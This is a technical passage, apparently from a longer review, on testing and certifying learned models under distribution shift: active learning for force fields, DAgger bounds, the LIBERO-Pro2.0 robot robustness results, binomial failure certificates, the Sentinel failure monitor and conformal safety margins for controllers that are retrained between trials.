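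Even within one round, data selected for their difficulty are not a random sample of what the model will encounter in use, so neither their average error nor the 3/n rule applies directly to deployment. The selection threshold can also change. When the aluminium in a FLARE simulation melted, the model's estimated noise level rose sharply because liquids are harder to model. The threshold for running DFT rose with it, so the program accepted more uncertainty in the liquid than in the solid.

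A frozen test set from outside the loop makes errors comparable across rounds. But it uses up DFT calculations that could have supplied training data, and it can't reveal errors in configurations that nobody thought to include. It can also lose its independence, since Behler and colleagues warn that structures from popular benchmarks tend to end up in the training sets of later models, usually by accident.

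Fresh DFT calculations along a new simulation test the model on the configurations that the simulation reaches. Vandermause and colleagues' ten checks were quick, but if each check either passed or failed, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence. Jinnouchi and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 configurations to correct their predicted melting points, while their training sets typically contained fewer than 500. With one version of DFT, the correction raised silicon's predicted melting point from 1,207 to 1,298 kelvin but left germanium's at 814, so the value of such checks can be hard to predict. The checks can also miss an energy barrier that the model greatly overestimates, because the simulated atoms may never cross it and no check would then include a crossing. The errors found in these checks are not directly comparable between rounds, because each model produces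 its own simulation.

A learning curve shows how error on a fixed test set changes with the amount of training data, which helps separate the effect of better selection from that of more data. It requires many training runs. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) trains 72 models to compare two ways of collecting data for three materials, at four training-set sizes with three random seeds each. When a curve levels off, the model may have learned everything it needs, or the data-collection loop may have stopped finding what is missing. The curve can't distinguish these cases if the test set has the same gaps as the training data.

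### Selected data against random data

Bi and colleagues used a fixed test set to compare active learning with random selection. They started with a network trained on liquid water and added ice configurations from a pool of 1,140. The test set contained 500 liquid and 490 ice configurations, and each result below is an average over three training runs.

| Training data | Average energy error (meV per atom) | Average force error (eV/Å) | Energy error on the worst 1% | Force error on the worst 1% |
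|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random ice configurations added | 11.9 | 0.12 | 103.7 | 0.80 |
| 50 selected by ensemble spread | 2.2 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.095 |
| Full set of 3,955 configurations | 1.3 | 0.043 | 5.4 | 0.102 |

This is strong evidence that selection can reduce the number of DFT calculations needed. Force errors on the worst 1% matter most for stability, and with 100 added configurations, random selection still left them about three times as large as those of the model trained on the full set. But the pool and the test set contained the same groups of ice structures, so data that covered the pool well were bound to cover the test set well too. A long simulation may reach configurations unlike any in the pool.

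Bi and colleagues also applied active learning to a concentrated lithium electrolyte. The original general-purpose model ran stably but arranged the atoms unrealistically. The last-layer uncertainty revealed this before the team ran any new DFT calculations. After several rounds of retraining, the simulations reproduced the reference density and the arrangement of oxygen around lithium.

Repeated rounds of active learning did not stabilise SchNet, however, and Usman and colleagues concluded that active learning does not guarantee stability within a fixed number of DFT calculations. Data selected for one model may also be inadequate for another. In the study of metal surfaces, the initial data came from an active-learning loop run with MACE and included roughly 500 structures for each type of system. Two other models trained on these data, DP and DP-MP, were unstable, often because ions came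 too close to the surface. According to Zheng and Fung, repeated retraining and extra quantum calculations can also require too much computation for active learning to be practical, which was one reason they tried pretraining on a physical formula.

Chepkasov and colleagues found that active learning often cuts the number of reference calculations tenfold for models of a single material. They note that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or varied sample on the intended task. A fair test of stability would retrain several copies of a model on actively selected configurations and several on the same number of random ones, then run long simulations with each from many starting points. If half the simulations failed with random data and a fifth failed with selected data, about 40 independent runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting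 the difference. At the speed Usman and colleagues measured for NequIP, 80 runs of a million steps each would take about 400 processor-hours.

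## Robot policies: stress tests, failure bounds and monitors

A robot arm can learn a task from recordings of people steering it. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs the robot's camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment with the movement the person chose. Engineers fit a network to these pairs to produce a policy, a function from observations to movements. The policy's movements affect its next observations, so every run is a rollout, as with a learned force field. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so if the gripper drifts two centimetres from where a person would have put it, the view is slightly unfamiliar. The next movement is then less accurate, and the gripper may drift further.

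Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell set out how bad this can get in their 2011 paper *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy departs from the expert's choice on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert meets. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

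T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policy makes one mistake per task on average (Tε = 1), and that mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the bound is 100, or every step in the task. A policy reaches this bound if it always makes a mistake on the first step and never recovers. Its held-out error is still only 1%, because it makes one wrong choice in 100. If the 1% risk instead applies independently at every step and the robot never recovers, the held-out error is the same, but about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average.

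The bound can be much lower if ε is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, with an expert supplying the right movement for each. The extra cost is then at most of order uTε, where u is the most that one wrong movement can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a cup nudged sideways, u is small and the bound is of order Tε, which is 1 in this example. For a cup knocked off the table, u could be close to 100, and the second bound would be no better than the first.

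DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the training method that Ross and his co-authors built on this result:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run the policy, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert for the right movement in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The training data change each round by design, as in active learning for force fields, but here the labels come from a person instead of a quantum calculation. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the series, which may not be the last.

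People find it awkward to name the right movement for a robot they are not steering, so later versions let them take the controls. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes several. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to step in, and the corrections become new demonstrations. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may ask. HIL-SERL combined human corrections with trial and error on real robots and reached near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. That result applies to the conditions in which people were there to correct the robot.

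### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Many recent robots use vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cream cheese on the bowl". These policies are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many now succeed more than 90% of the time. But the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Two extensions, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, test policies on tasks that begin with different objects, positions, instructions or surroundings from those in training.

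The newest extension, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), adds shifts that begin during the task. It has 20 of these runtime shifts and 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot moves. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four groups. The table gives success rates for five of the policies under static shifts, averaged over the four groups.

| Policy | No change (%) | Object moved (%) | Object replaced (%) | Instruction reworded (%) | Camera moved (%) |
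|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 94.6 | 15.4 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 51.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 94.6 | 16.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 64.2 | 54.2 | 93.3 | 38.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 60.4 | 42.9 | 97.1 | 6.3 |

A policy's success rate on the standard tasks is a poor guide to its results in these columns. OpenVLA-OFT and MolmoAct2 are almost equal on the standard tasks, but MolmoAct2 succeeds twice as often as OpenVLA-OFT when the object has moved. All five policies do badly when the camera has moved, even though the task is the same.

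Rewording the instruction does almost no harm, but this may only show that the policies pay little attention to it. When meaningless tokens replaced the instruction, policies produced nearly identical movements. Policies also made grasping movements for an object that was no longer there, and reached for the place where an object had usually been in training. According to the benchmark's paper, these observations don't prove the policies have memorised the tasks, but they do make the high scores on standard LIBERO less impressive.

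The averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. The replacement column is low partly because 15 of the 17 policies failed every run in one group, which involved putting a food item in a basket. Each group has only two tasks, so these failures may reflect the particular replacement objects more than a general weakness. Timing was a more widespread problem. Under a static shift in control timing, such as a fixed delay, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs.

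Extra training helps when it includes the right kind of change. π0.5 received further training on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations each, covering five kinds of change. Its average success on the test tasks under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from cases with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With camera changes, success reached only 20.8%. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, did no better on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s static shifts than a similar version trained without that data (59.2% against 59.3%).

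### Changes during the task

If a cup slides away mid-reach, a person reaches for its new position, but many robot policies can't. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 36.3% of runs when the target moved before the start and in 5.4% when it moved during the approach. For π0.5, the figures were 73.3% and 50.4%. Across all 17 policies, the runtime shifts lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

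Static tests can overstate or understate how well a policy handles changes during a task. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the plate or basket had moved beforehand and in 29.2% when it moved mid-task, but a camera change was far worse beforehand (6.3%) than mid-task (60.8%). The two camera results are only loosely comparable, because the static change lasts for the whole run and the runtime change may be a brief shake. Still, a developer who tested only static shifts would have thought camera changes were the more urgent problem, even though moving the plate or basket caused more failures mid-task.

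Averages over kinds of change can also hide a near-total failure. LingBot-VA had the highest average success under runtime shifts, 81.8%. One of those shifts moves the object out of the gripper and back onto the table, as if the robot had dropped it. LingBot-VA recovered in about 1% of these runs, while π0.5, with a lower average, recovered in 66%, which makes π0.5 the better choice for a robot that drops things.

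Several changes at once can be much worse than each alone. One static shift alters the shape and position of an object and its container so that the fit is tighter. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs with this shift, and in 87% to 99% when an object's colour changed. If the effects of the two changes were independent, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in about 66% of runs with both (0.696 × 0.942). With both changes, it succeeded in 12.5%, and the other four policies succeeded in between 9% and 13%.

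That collapse may be due as much to the scenes as to the policies. Five very different policies all had success rates near 12.5%, which is exactly one task in eight. The same would happen if the combined changes had made seven of the eight tasks impossible. Reviewers checked 1,648 altered scenes over six rounds to make sure that the robot could still do each task, but each of those scenes had only one change. The results for other combinations look more believable. When the container moved and the object also fell from the gripper, π0.5's success rate dropped to 22.9%, while the other four policies ranged from 0% to 1.3%.

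Observing more often did not consistently help robots handle mid-task changes. Their policies usually predict a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carry out some or all of it before observing again. Under five of the harder runtime shifts, average success was 21.6% when robots completed each chunk, 24.1% when they stopped halfway, and 19.2% when they stopped after an eighth. More frequent observations give a policy fresher information, but it must still be able to respond to it correctly.

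### Certifying a failure rate

Stress tests reveal weaknesses, but a buyer may need a number to put in a contract. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for policies whose vendor does not reveal how they work. The paper tries the test on simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), but the statistics would be the same for a policy learned from demonstrations.

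An episode counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds a safety budget, a limit on the total penalty it may collect for unsafe behaviour. Both criteria are needed because a robot can meet one without meeting the other. A four-legged robot trained with a method called TRPO failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A robot that fell over immediately would stay within the budget but fail the task.

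For each condition the team ran 10,000 independent episodes and counted the failures. The earlier formula for clean test runs covers only the case of no failures. With k failures in n episodes, the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had only a small chance δ:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

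C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. When k is 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, the formula for clean runs.

The team tested each robot under nine conditions, combining three levels of sensor noise with three levels of movement noise. If each of the nine bounds had an independent 10% chance of being too low, at least one would be too low 61% of the time. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 10% by nine to get δ = 0.0111 for each condition. This keeps the chance that any of the nine bounds is too low to at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent.

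A condition passes if its upper bound is no more than 5%. The table shows the bounds for a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, under Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Noise levels are relative to the full range of each measurement or movement.

| Sensor noise | No movement noise | Movement noise 0.05 | Movement noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28%, pass | 3.52%, pass | 3.37%, pass |
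| 0.05 | 40.0%, fail | 40.8%, fail | 40.7%, fail |
| 0.10 | 68.5%, fail | 68.4%, fail | 69.2%, fail |

In the first cell, 287 of 10,000 episodes failed, or 2.87%, and the bound adds 0.41 percentage points to allow for chance. The certificate covers only this trained policy in this simulator, with perfect sensors and the three tested levels of movement noise. It doesn't cover sensor noise of 0.01, which nobody tested. The four-legged robot did even worse. Its best policy passed with no noise, with a bound of 1.04%, but failed in 92% of episodes when sensor noise reached 0.05.

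The result depends on the kind of noise. The wheeled robot passed all nine conditions under an attack that could alter each value only within a fixed limit. A certificate for one kind of noise therefore cannot be used to predict the result under another, even if the noise levels look similar. The correction covers only the nine conditions for one policy and one kind of noise. Someone who tests many policies under many kinds of noise and keeps the passes has more than a 10% chance of keeping at least one false certificate.

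GS and colleagues also tested a simulated car. Its best policy narrowly missed the threshold without noise, with a failure bound of 5.10%, but met it with movement noise of 0.05, with a bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't make the policy safer, since chance could easily produce the difference between the measured failure rates of 4.60% and 4.44%. Moving the obstacles had a much larger effect, raising the failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9% even in the mild version.

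The definition of failure matters as much as the statistics. For the wheeled robot under attack, the average bound over the nine conditions was 3.3% with a safety budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. Averaging the bounds can also mislead. The four-legged robot passed under attack with an average bound of 3.2%, although it failed two of the nine conditions individually.

Testing can take far fewer episodes when a policy rarely fails. To certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a single condition, and 88 each are enough for nine conditions. If 100 episodes fail, a single condition needs 2,275 in total. A simulator can run any of these tests quickly, whereas Waymo had to drive its miles on real roads. But any error in the simulator carries over to the bound, and a physical robot that takes two minutes per episode would need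 nearly two weeks of continuous work to complete 10,000 episodes of a single condition.

### Who judges the robot

Wan and colleagues compare methods of evaluating robots by their availability and credibility. A method is more available when it needs few resources, gives results early and can be repeated often. It is more credible when a good score is stronger evidence of how the robot will perform on the actual task. They find that more available methods are generally less credible.

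Real trials judged by people are the most credible form of evaluation, but also the least available. People can judge performance on any task, including whether a robot folded a shirt neatly, but they are sometimes inconsistent. RoboArena reduces bias by having people compare two policies without knowing which is which.

Simulators can check the final state automatically. LIBERO, for instance, tests whether the object ended up in the right place. Each run costs almost nothing, but simulation raises the same doubts about accuracy here as it does for driving. Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what would happen next. The video can show a robot succeeding where the real one would fail, so somebody has to judge the video's accuracy as well as the robot's performance.

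A learned judge is a network that scores recordings. It can score every moment of thousands of recordings, but its scores may be wrong for scenes unlike its training data. A new camera angle could cause errors in both the policy and the judge.

Formal checks test behaviour against a written rule. Suppose the rule is that the gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table. Closing at 0.10 metres satisfies it with a margin of 0.15 metres, while closing at 0.30 metres violates it by 0.05 metres. Other formal methods calculate every position the arm could reach during a planned movement and reject the plan if the arm would touch an obstacle in any of them. Such a check can prove that the arm will hit nothing, but only if the robot has located the obstacles correctly and the model of the arm's motion is accurate, and it doesn't show that the arm will pick up the right cup.

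### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A biased simulator can still be useful if somebody measures the bias. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, runs the same randomly chosen scenes in the simulator and on the real robot, then applies the average difference to a much larger set of simulated runs:

corrected success rate = simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

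Suppose a policy succeeds in 88% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In another 50 scenes, the engineers run it both in simulation and on a real robot. The simulated robot succeeds in 45 and the real one in 37, and the real robot fails in every scene where the simulated one fails. The average difference is (37 − 45) / 50 = −0.16, so the corrected success rate is 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72, or 72%.

The 50 real trials alone would have given 74%, so the benefit is mainly in precision. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the engineers repeated the experiment, falls from about 6.2 percentage points to 5.3. Reaching 5.3 with only real trials would take about 69. Apurva Badithela and colleagues reported similar savings in 2025 with their method SureSim, which cut the number of hardware trials needed by 20% to 25%.

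The saving depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenes as the real robot. If its failures in the example were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would be about 7.6 points, and the engineers would do better without the simulator. A simulator that always overestimates the success rate by the same amount is easier to correct than one that gets the average right but fails in the wrong scenes.

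The correction is also valid only for the mix of scenes in the paired trials. If all 50 took place in daylight, the measured bias may be wrong at night. Engineers who want to use a simulator to test a moved camera need some real trials with a moved camera.

### Alarms while the robot works

Tests can't cover everything that happens in a kitchen or warehouse, so a monitor can watch the robot during use. Christopher Agia, Rohan Sinha and colleagues built Sentinel, a monitor that checks for two kinds of failure, and described it in the 2024 paper *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*.

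The first sign of failure Sentinel checks for is inconsistent action. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements, carries out eight, takes a new observation and predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, and if the policy is handling the scene well, they should mostly agree. If one plan goes left around a box and the next goes right, the robot may be failing to commit to a route. Because these policies choose among possible plans at random, Sentinel compares many sampled plans instead of just two, and adds up the disagreement over the run.

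A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent. For example, it may keep pushing against a closed drawer for a minute. The ensembles of force fields had the same weakness, since networks that share an error make similar predictions. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, to check recent video for whether the robot is making progress. This check is slower, but a stalled robot is usually less urgent than an erratic one. Together the two detectors caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

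The threshold for inconsistency comes from conformal prediction, which uses past results to set a limit on future ones. Suppose engineers record the inconsistency scores of 99 successful runs and set the alarm to go off above the 95th lowest score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Under new lighting, successful runs may have higher scores, in which case the 5% limit no longer holds.

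Whether a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are acceptable depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If the robot fails in 2% of 1,000 runs, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 failures and raises 49 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms are false. If a shift raises the failure rate to 30%, the same monitor catches 270 of the 300 failures and raises 35 false alarms. Operators may learn to ignore the alarm before the shift, when most alarms are false.

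An alarm is useful only if the robot can then do something safe. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared three responses to a runtime shift with carrying on as before. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies. Moving the arm back to its earlier position made little difference to those four. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five by 17 to 41 points, which is unsurprising when the object is no longer where it was in that run.

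Pausing will probably help less in practice than it did in these experiments. After a pause, success was close to the rate with no disturbance, even in runs where the target had moved. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of those runs, compared with 73.3% when the target had moved before the start. The pause probably let the disturbance pass or kept it from having its full effect, rather than helping the policy cope with it. The experimenters also controlled the timing of the disturbance, so the pause didn't depend on a monitor that might miss the disturbance or react late. The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 16 points by pausing, so developers need to test even this cautious response on each policy.

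Pausing is also safe only in some situations. An arm above an empty table can stop and wait, but an arm pouring boiling water can't just freeze, and a drone has to land somewhere. For many tasks the best response is to stop and call a person, if the alarm comes early enough and the person isn't already busy with a false alarm. The person's corrections can then become training data, as in HG-DAgger. After retraining, the engineers have to set the alarm threshold again, because they set it using successful runs of the old policy. The failure bound also needs new episodes unless its calibration allows for policy updates.

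## Robot controllers retrained between trials

When engineers update a robot's controller after each round of trials, they set its safety margin from errors recorded in earlier runs. But a new margin changes how the robot moves, which changes the errors. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to choose the next margin before seeing any runs with it. They tested it in simulation by balancing a pendulum, crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles, and flying a quadcopter between columns.

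Each controller uses a model that predicts how a command will change the robot's state. The pendulum's model is learned from data, while the other two use simplified physics. The models stay fixed, and each update changes only the margin and therefore the controller. A safety filter makes the smallest change to each command that satisfies a condition. Let h be a number that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall. The filter requires

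predicted rate of change of h + c × h ≥ r × (steepness of h)

where c sets how quickly the robot may approach danger and r is the margin for errors in the model. For distance from a wall the steepness is 1, so the robot may approach at no more than c × h − r. With c = 1 per second and r = 0.2 metres per second, it may approach at 0.8 metres per second from a metre away, and must stop at 0.2 metres. If the model's predicted velocity is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres per second, the robot cannot reach the wall. The pendulum task uses a similar condition to bring the pendulum steadily towards upright.

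Each run's score is the model's largest error at any moment during the run. If the margin r is at least as large as the score, the robot stays safe for the whole run. Nobody knows the score in advance, so r has to be set using past runs.

### A margin from 19 past runs

Split conformal prediction turns past scores into a limit on the next one. The engineers set aside some runs for calibration, which they did not use to fit the model, and sort their scores. With n scores and an acceptable miss rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest score, where

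k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

With 19 past scores and a 10% miss rate, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the limit is the second-highest score. As with Sentinel's alarm threshold, the next score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being within the limit. With fewer than nine past scores, k exceeds n and the method gives an infinite limit.

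The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model produces large scores and a wide margin. It does require past and future scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. Wan and colleagues describe another use, in programs that predict whether a robot's coming movements will satisfy a written rule. If the predicted clearance is 0.15 metres and the limit on prediction errors is 0.05 metres, the program can use a clearance of only 0.10 metres.

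The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 scores, there is a 42% chance that the limit they actually get covers less than 90% of future runs, and an 8% chance that it covers less than 80%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted 95% confidence in the particular limit used in the maze, so they lowered the miss rate in the calculation from α to

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

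where δ = 0.05 is the permitted chance of a bad calibration set. With n = 200 and α = 0.1, this gives about 1.3%. The limit becomes the 198th of 200 scores instead of the 181st. With fewer than 150 runs the adjusted miss rate would be negative, and the method could not be used at all.

### How a margin can cause the failure it was meant to prevent

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a small example in which recalibration turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state is a single number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The model predicts that a positive command raises x, but the command actually lowers it.

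The engineers calibrate with a constant command of −0.3. This command raises x, the opposite of what the model predicts, so every run is safe. The runs last 2 units of time, and the model's errors give a 90% limit of about 1.34. The engineers use this limit as the margin in the safety filter, with c = 0.5. The filter now issues positive commands to keep x away from zero, but in every run these commands drive x below zero within 1.2 units of time, and the model's error exceeds 1.34.

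The example shows that a margin that is valid for one controller can have 0% coverage for a second controller built using that margin. More calibration runs with the old controller would not help. The example doesn't suggest that such failures are common, since few engineers would deploy a model with the direction reversed.

### Giving some past runs more weight

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct the limit for this kind of shift, in which only the frequency of the inputs changes. Each calibration score gets a weight proportional to the density ratio:

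w(x) = probability density of x in deployment / probability density of x in calibration

The new case also gets a weight, placed at an infinite score because its true score is unknown. The limit is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

Suppose that 16 of the 19 calibration runs started in the open and three near an obstacle, and that those three had the highest scores. Starts near the obstacle then become twice as common relative to starts in the open. For a new run starting near the obstacle, the total weight is 16 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 24, and 90% of that is 21.6. The weights of the lowest 18 scores add up to only 20, so the limit rises to the highest score. If starts near the obstacle instead become four times as common, the total weight is 32, and 90% of that is 28.8. The weights of all 19 scores add up to only 28, so the limit is infinite. This is correct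 because three runs near the obstacle are too few to support a finite limit.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%. Engineers rarely know these weights, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, as with Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. Weights estimated with two kinds of classifier each gave 91.0% coverage. These inputs had only five dimensions, though, and the weights are much harder to estimate for camera images.

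Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, as if there were fewer scores. A common estimate of the effective number is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With weights of 4 in the example above, the 19 runs count as about 12. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can reduce the effective number of runs further. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case with a density ratio of about 21 in a rare region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although the formula above would reduce it by less than a quarter. The paper studies ways to get narrower limits in such cases.

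The method fails if deployment includes inputs that could not have appeared in calibration, because the density ratio is then undefined and there are no scores to reweight. The method also can't repair the maze controller, because the starting positions have the same distribution in every round. All the weights would be 1, even though the errors from each start would change. Treating the robot's whole path as the input doesn't solve this, since two controllers may never produce the same path.

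### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no advance knowledge of the shift. It changes the miss rate used in the calculation after each result:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the engineers' target miss rate, α_t is the rate used at step t, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss changes α_t by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045, which widens the next margin. A success raises α_t by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

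Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row take α_t to 0.055, 0.010 and −0.035. A negative value means an infinite margin, which cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Similarly, a value above 1 makes the method predict nothing, which guarantees a miss. Since α_t can never drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, misses and successes must balance in the long run. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by at most

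(0.9 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T) = 19/T

The bound guarantees a miss rate between 9% and 11% after 1,900 steps, however the data change, but it allows any miss rate after 19 steps.

The guarantee does not restrict when the misses occur. After 100 easy steps without a miss, α_t would be 0.6, and the margin would cover only the lowest 40% of past errors. If the robot then entered a difficult area, it could miss 14 times in a row before the margin became infinite. A method that alternated between nine infinite margins and one useless prediction would also have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

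In tests, the method did much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005. They show results for four stocks on which a fixed miss rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For each of the four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows strayed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. The method also worked well when they predicted votes in about 3,000 American counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The choice of score still mattered, because coverage varied much more when they measured volatility errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the prediction.

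Gibbs and Candès also proved that coverage is close to the target on average at a single step if the shift is small. But *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls three assumptions behind that result unrealistic: that the size of the shift is known, that the data follow a particular kind of random process, and that nobody refits the model. It gives a similar bound without them. Even so, the method needs the true result at every step, and the misses it uses to adjust may destroy a physical robot.

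### Adding the largest possible effect of the update

The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues works out the new margin before the updated controller runs. In round j, the robot makes many runs with the current controller, and conformal prediction gives a limit q_j on the model's error. The next controller may produce larger errors. Suppose the engineers can show that, from any given start, switching controllers raises the score by at most M_(j+1). Then

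new score ≤ old score + M_(j+1)

The old score is at most q_j in at least 90% of runs, so the new score is at most q_j + M_(j+1) in at least 90% of runs. M measures only the change in the score, so this holds even if the two controllers never produce the same path. Even a tiny update could cause this, and the total variation distance between their paths would then be 1.

There is still a circular problem, since M depends on the next controller, which depends on the next margin. The team resolves it with a sensitivity κ, the most that the score can change for each unit of change in the margin. The next margin r must satisfy

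r ≥ q_j + κ × |r − r_j|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q_j + κr_j) / (1 + κ), when q_j is below the current margin r_j
- (q_j − κr_j) / (1 − κ), when q_j is at or above it

Suppose the current margin is 2 and κ is 0.3. If the new limit on the error is 1.5, the margin can fall only to 2.1/1.3, or about 1.62, because changing the margin might itself raise the errors. If the new limit is 2.2, the margin rises to 1.6/0.7, or about 2.29.

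The method becomes too cautious when κ is large. With κ = 0.9, a limit of 2.2 would require a margin of 4, twice the current one, and the robot might no longer fit through a gap it used safely before. If κ is 1 or more, no margin is large enough, because each increase in the margin could raise the errors by at least as much.

The proved formula for κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, since a small difference in commands can grow into a large difference in position. In the maze, the controller's ordinary steering towards the goal has a gain of 0.6 and runs last 12 seconds, so the exponential term is at least e^7.2, or about 1,300. This would put κ in the hundreds, whereas the experiments used 0.3. The real sensitivity may well be far below the formula's value, because steering towards a shared goal tends to bring nearby paths together. The team notes that engineers can estimate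 part of κ from data, with some loss of confidence. But if 0.3 is too low, the guarantee fails, and a slightly larger margin could plausibly send a robot round the other side of an obstacle, where the errors are different.

### Results with and without the correction

The team compared four versions of each controller. One had no margin, one kept the margin from the first calibration, one used the latest limit q_j without adding M, and one used the full correction. The pendulum experiment ran for 10 rounds and the maze experiment for 20, with 200 calibration runs per round. The table gives results for the last round, from 100 test runs for the pendulum and 500 for the maze. Coverage is the share of runs in which the model's error stayed within the margin.

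| Controller | Pendulum: coverage | Pendulum: stable runs | Maze: margin | Maze: coverage | Maze: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 36% | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, without M | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with M | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Safety depended mainly on having some margin. In the maze, only the full correction met the 90% coverage target, but the other two margins prevented collisions just as well. The safety condition allows for an error pointing straight at an obstacle, so an error that exceeds the margin in another direction may do no harm. Each of the three had no failures in 500 runs, but by the 3/n rule its failure rate could still be up to 0.6%, so the test could have missed smaller differences in safety.

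In the maze, the correction made the final margin only about 2% larger than without M. Calibrating once was also enough for the pendulum, which is unsurprising because the team took this task from the study that proposed calibrating once.

Recalibration can remove unnecessary caution as well as add protection, and the quadcopter benefited in the first way. A large margin made it brake and turn sharply, which increased the model's errors. With the initial margin of 2, it tried to fly around the whole group of columns. Calibrating once reduced the margin to 0.671, but the quadcopter still got stuck. Repeated updates lowered the margin further, until the quadcopter could fly between the columns while keeping the required distance.

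A theorem guarantees that the margin settles close to a stable value if κ is below one third. The maze met this condition. The pendulum and quadcopter used κ values of 0.8 and 0.6, so the guarantee did not apply to them, but their margins still settled.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | What it must know about the shift | What it controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
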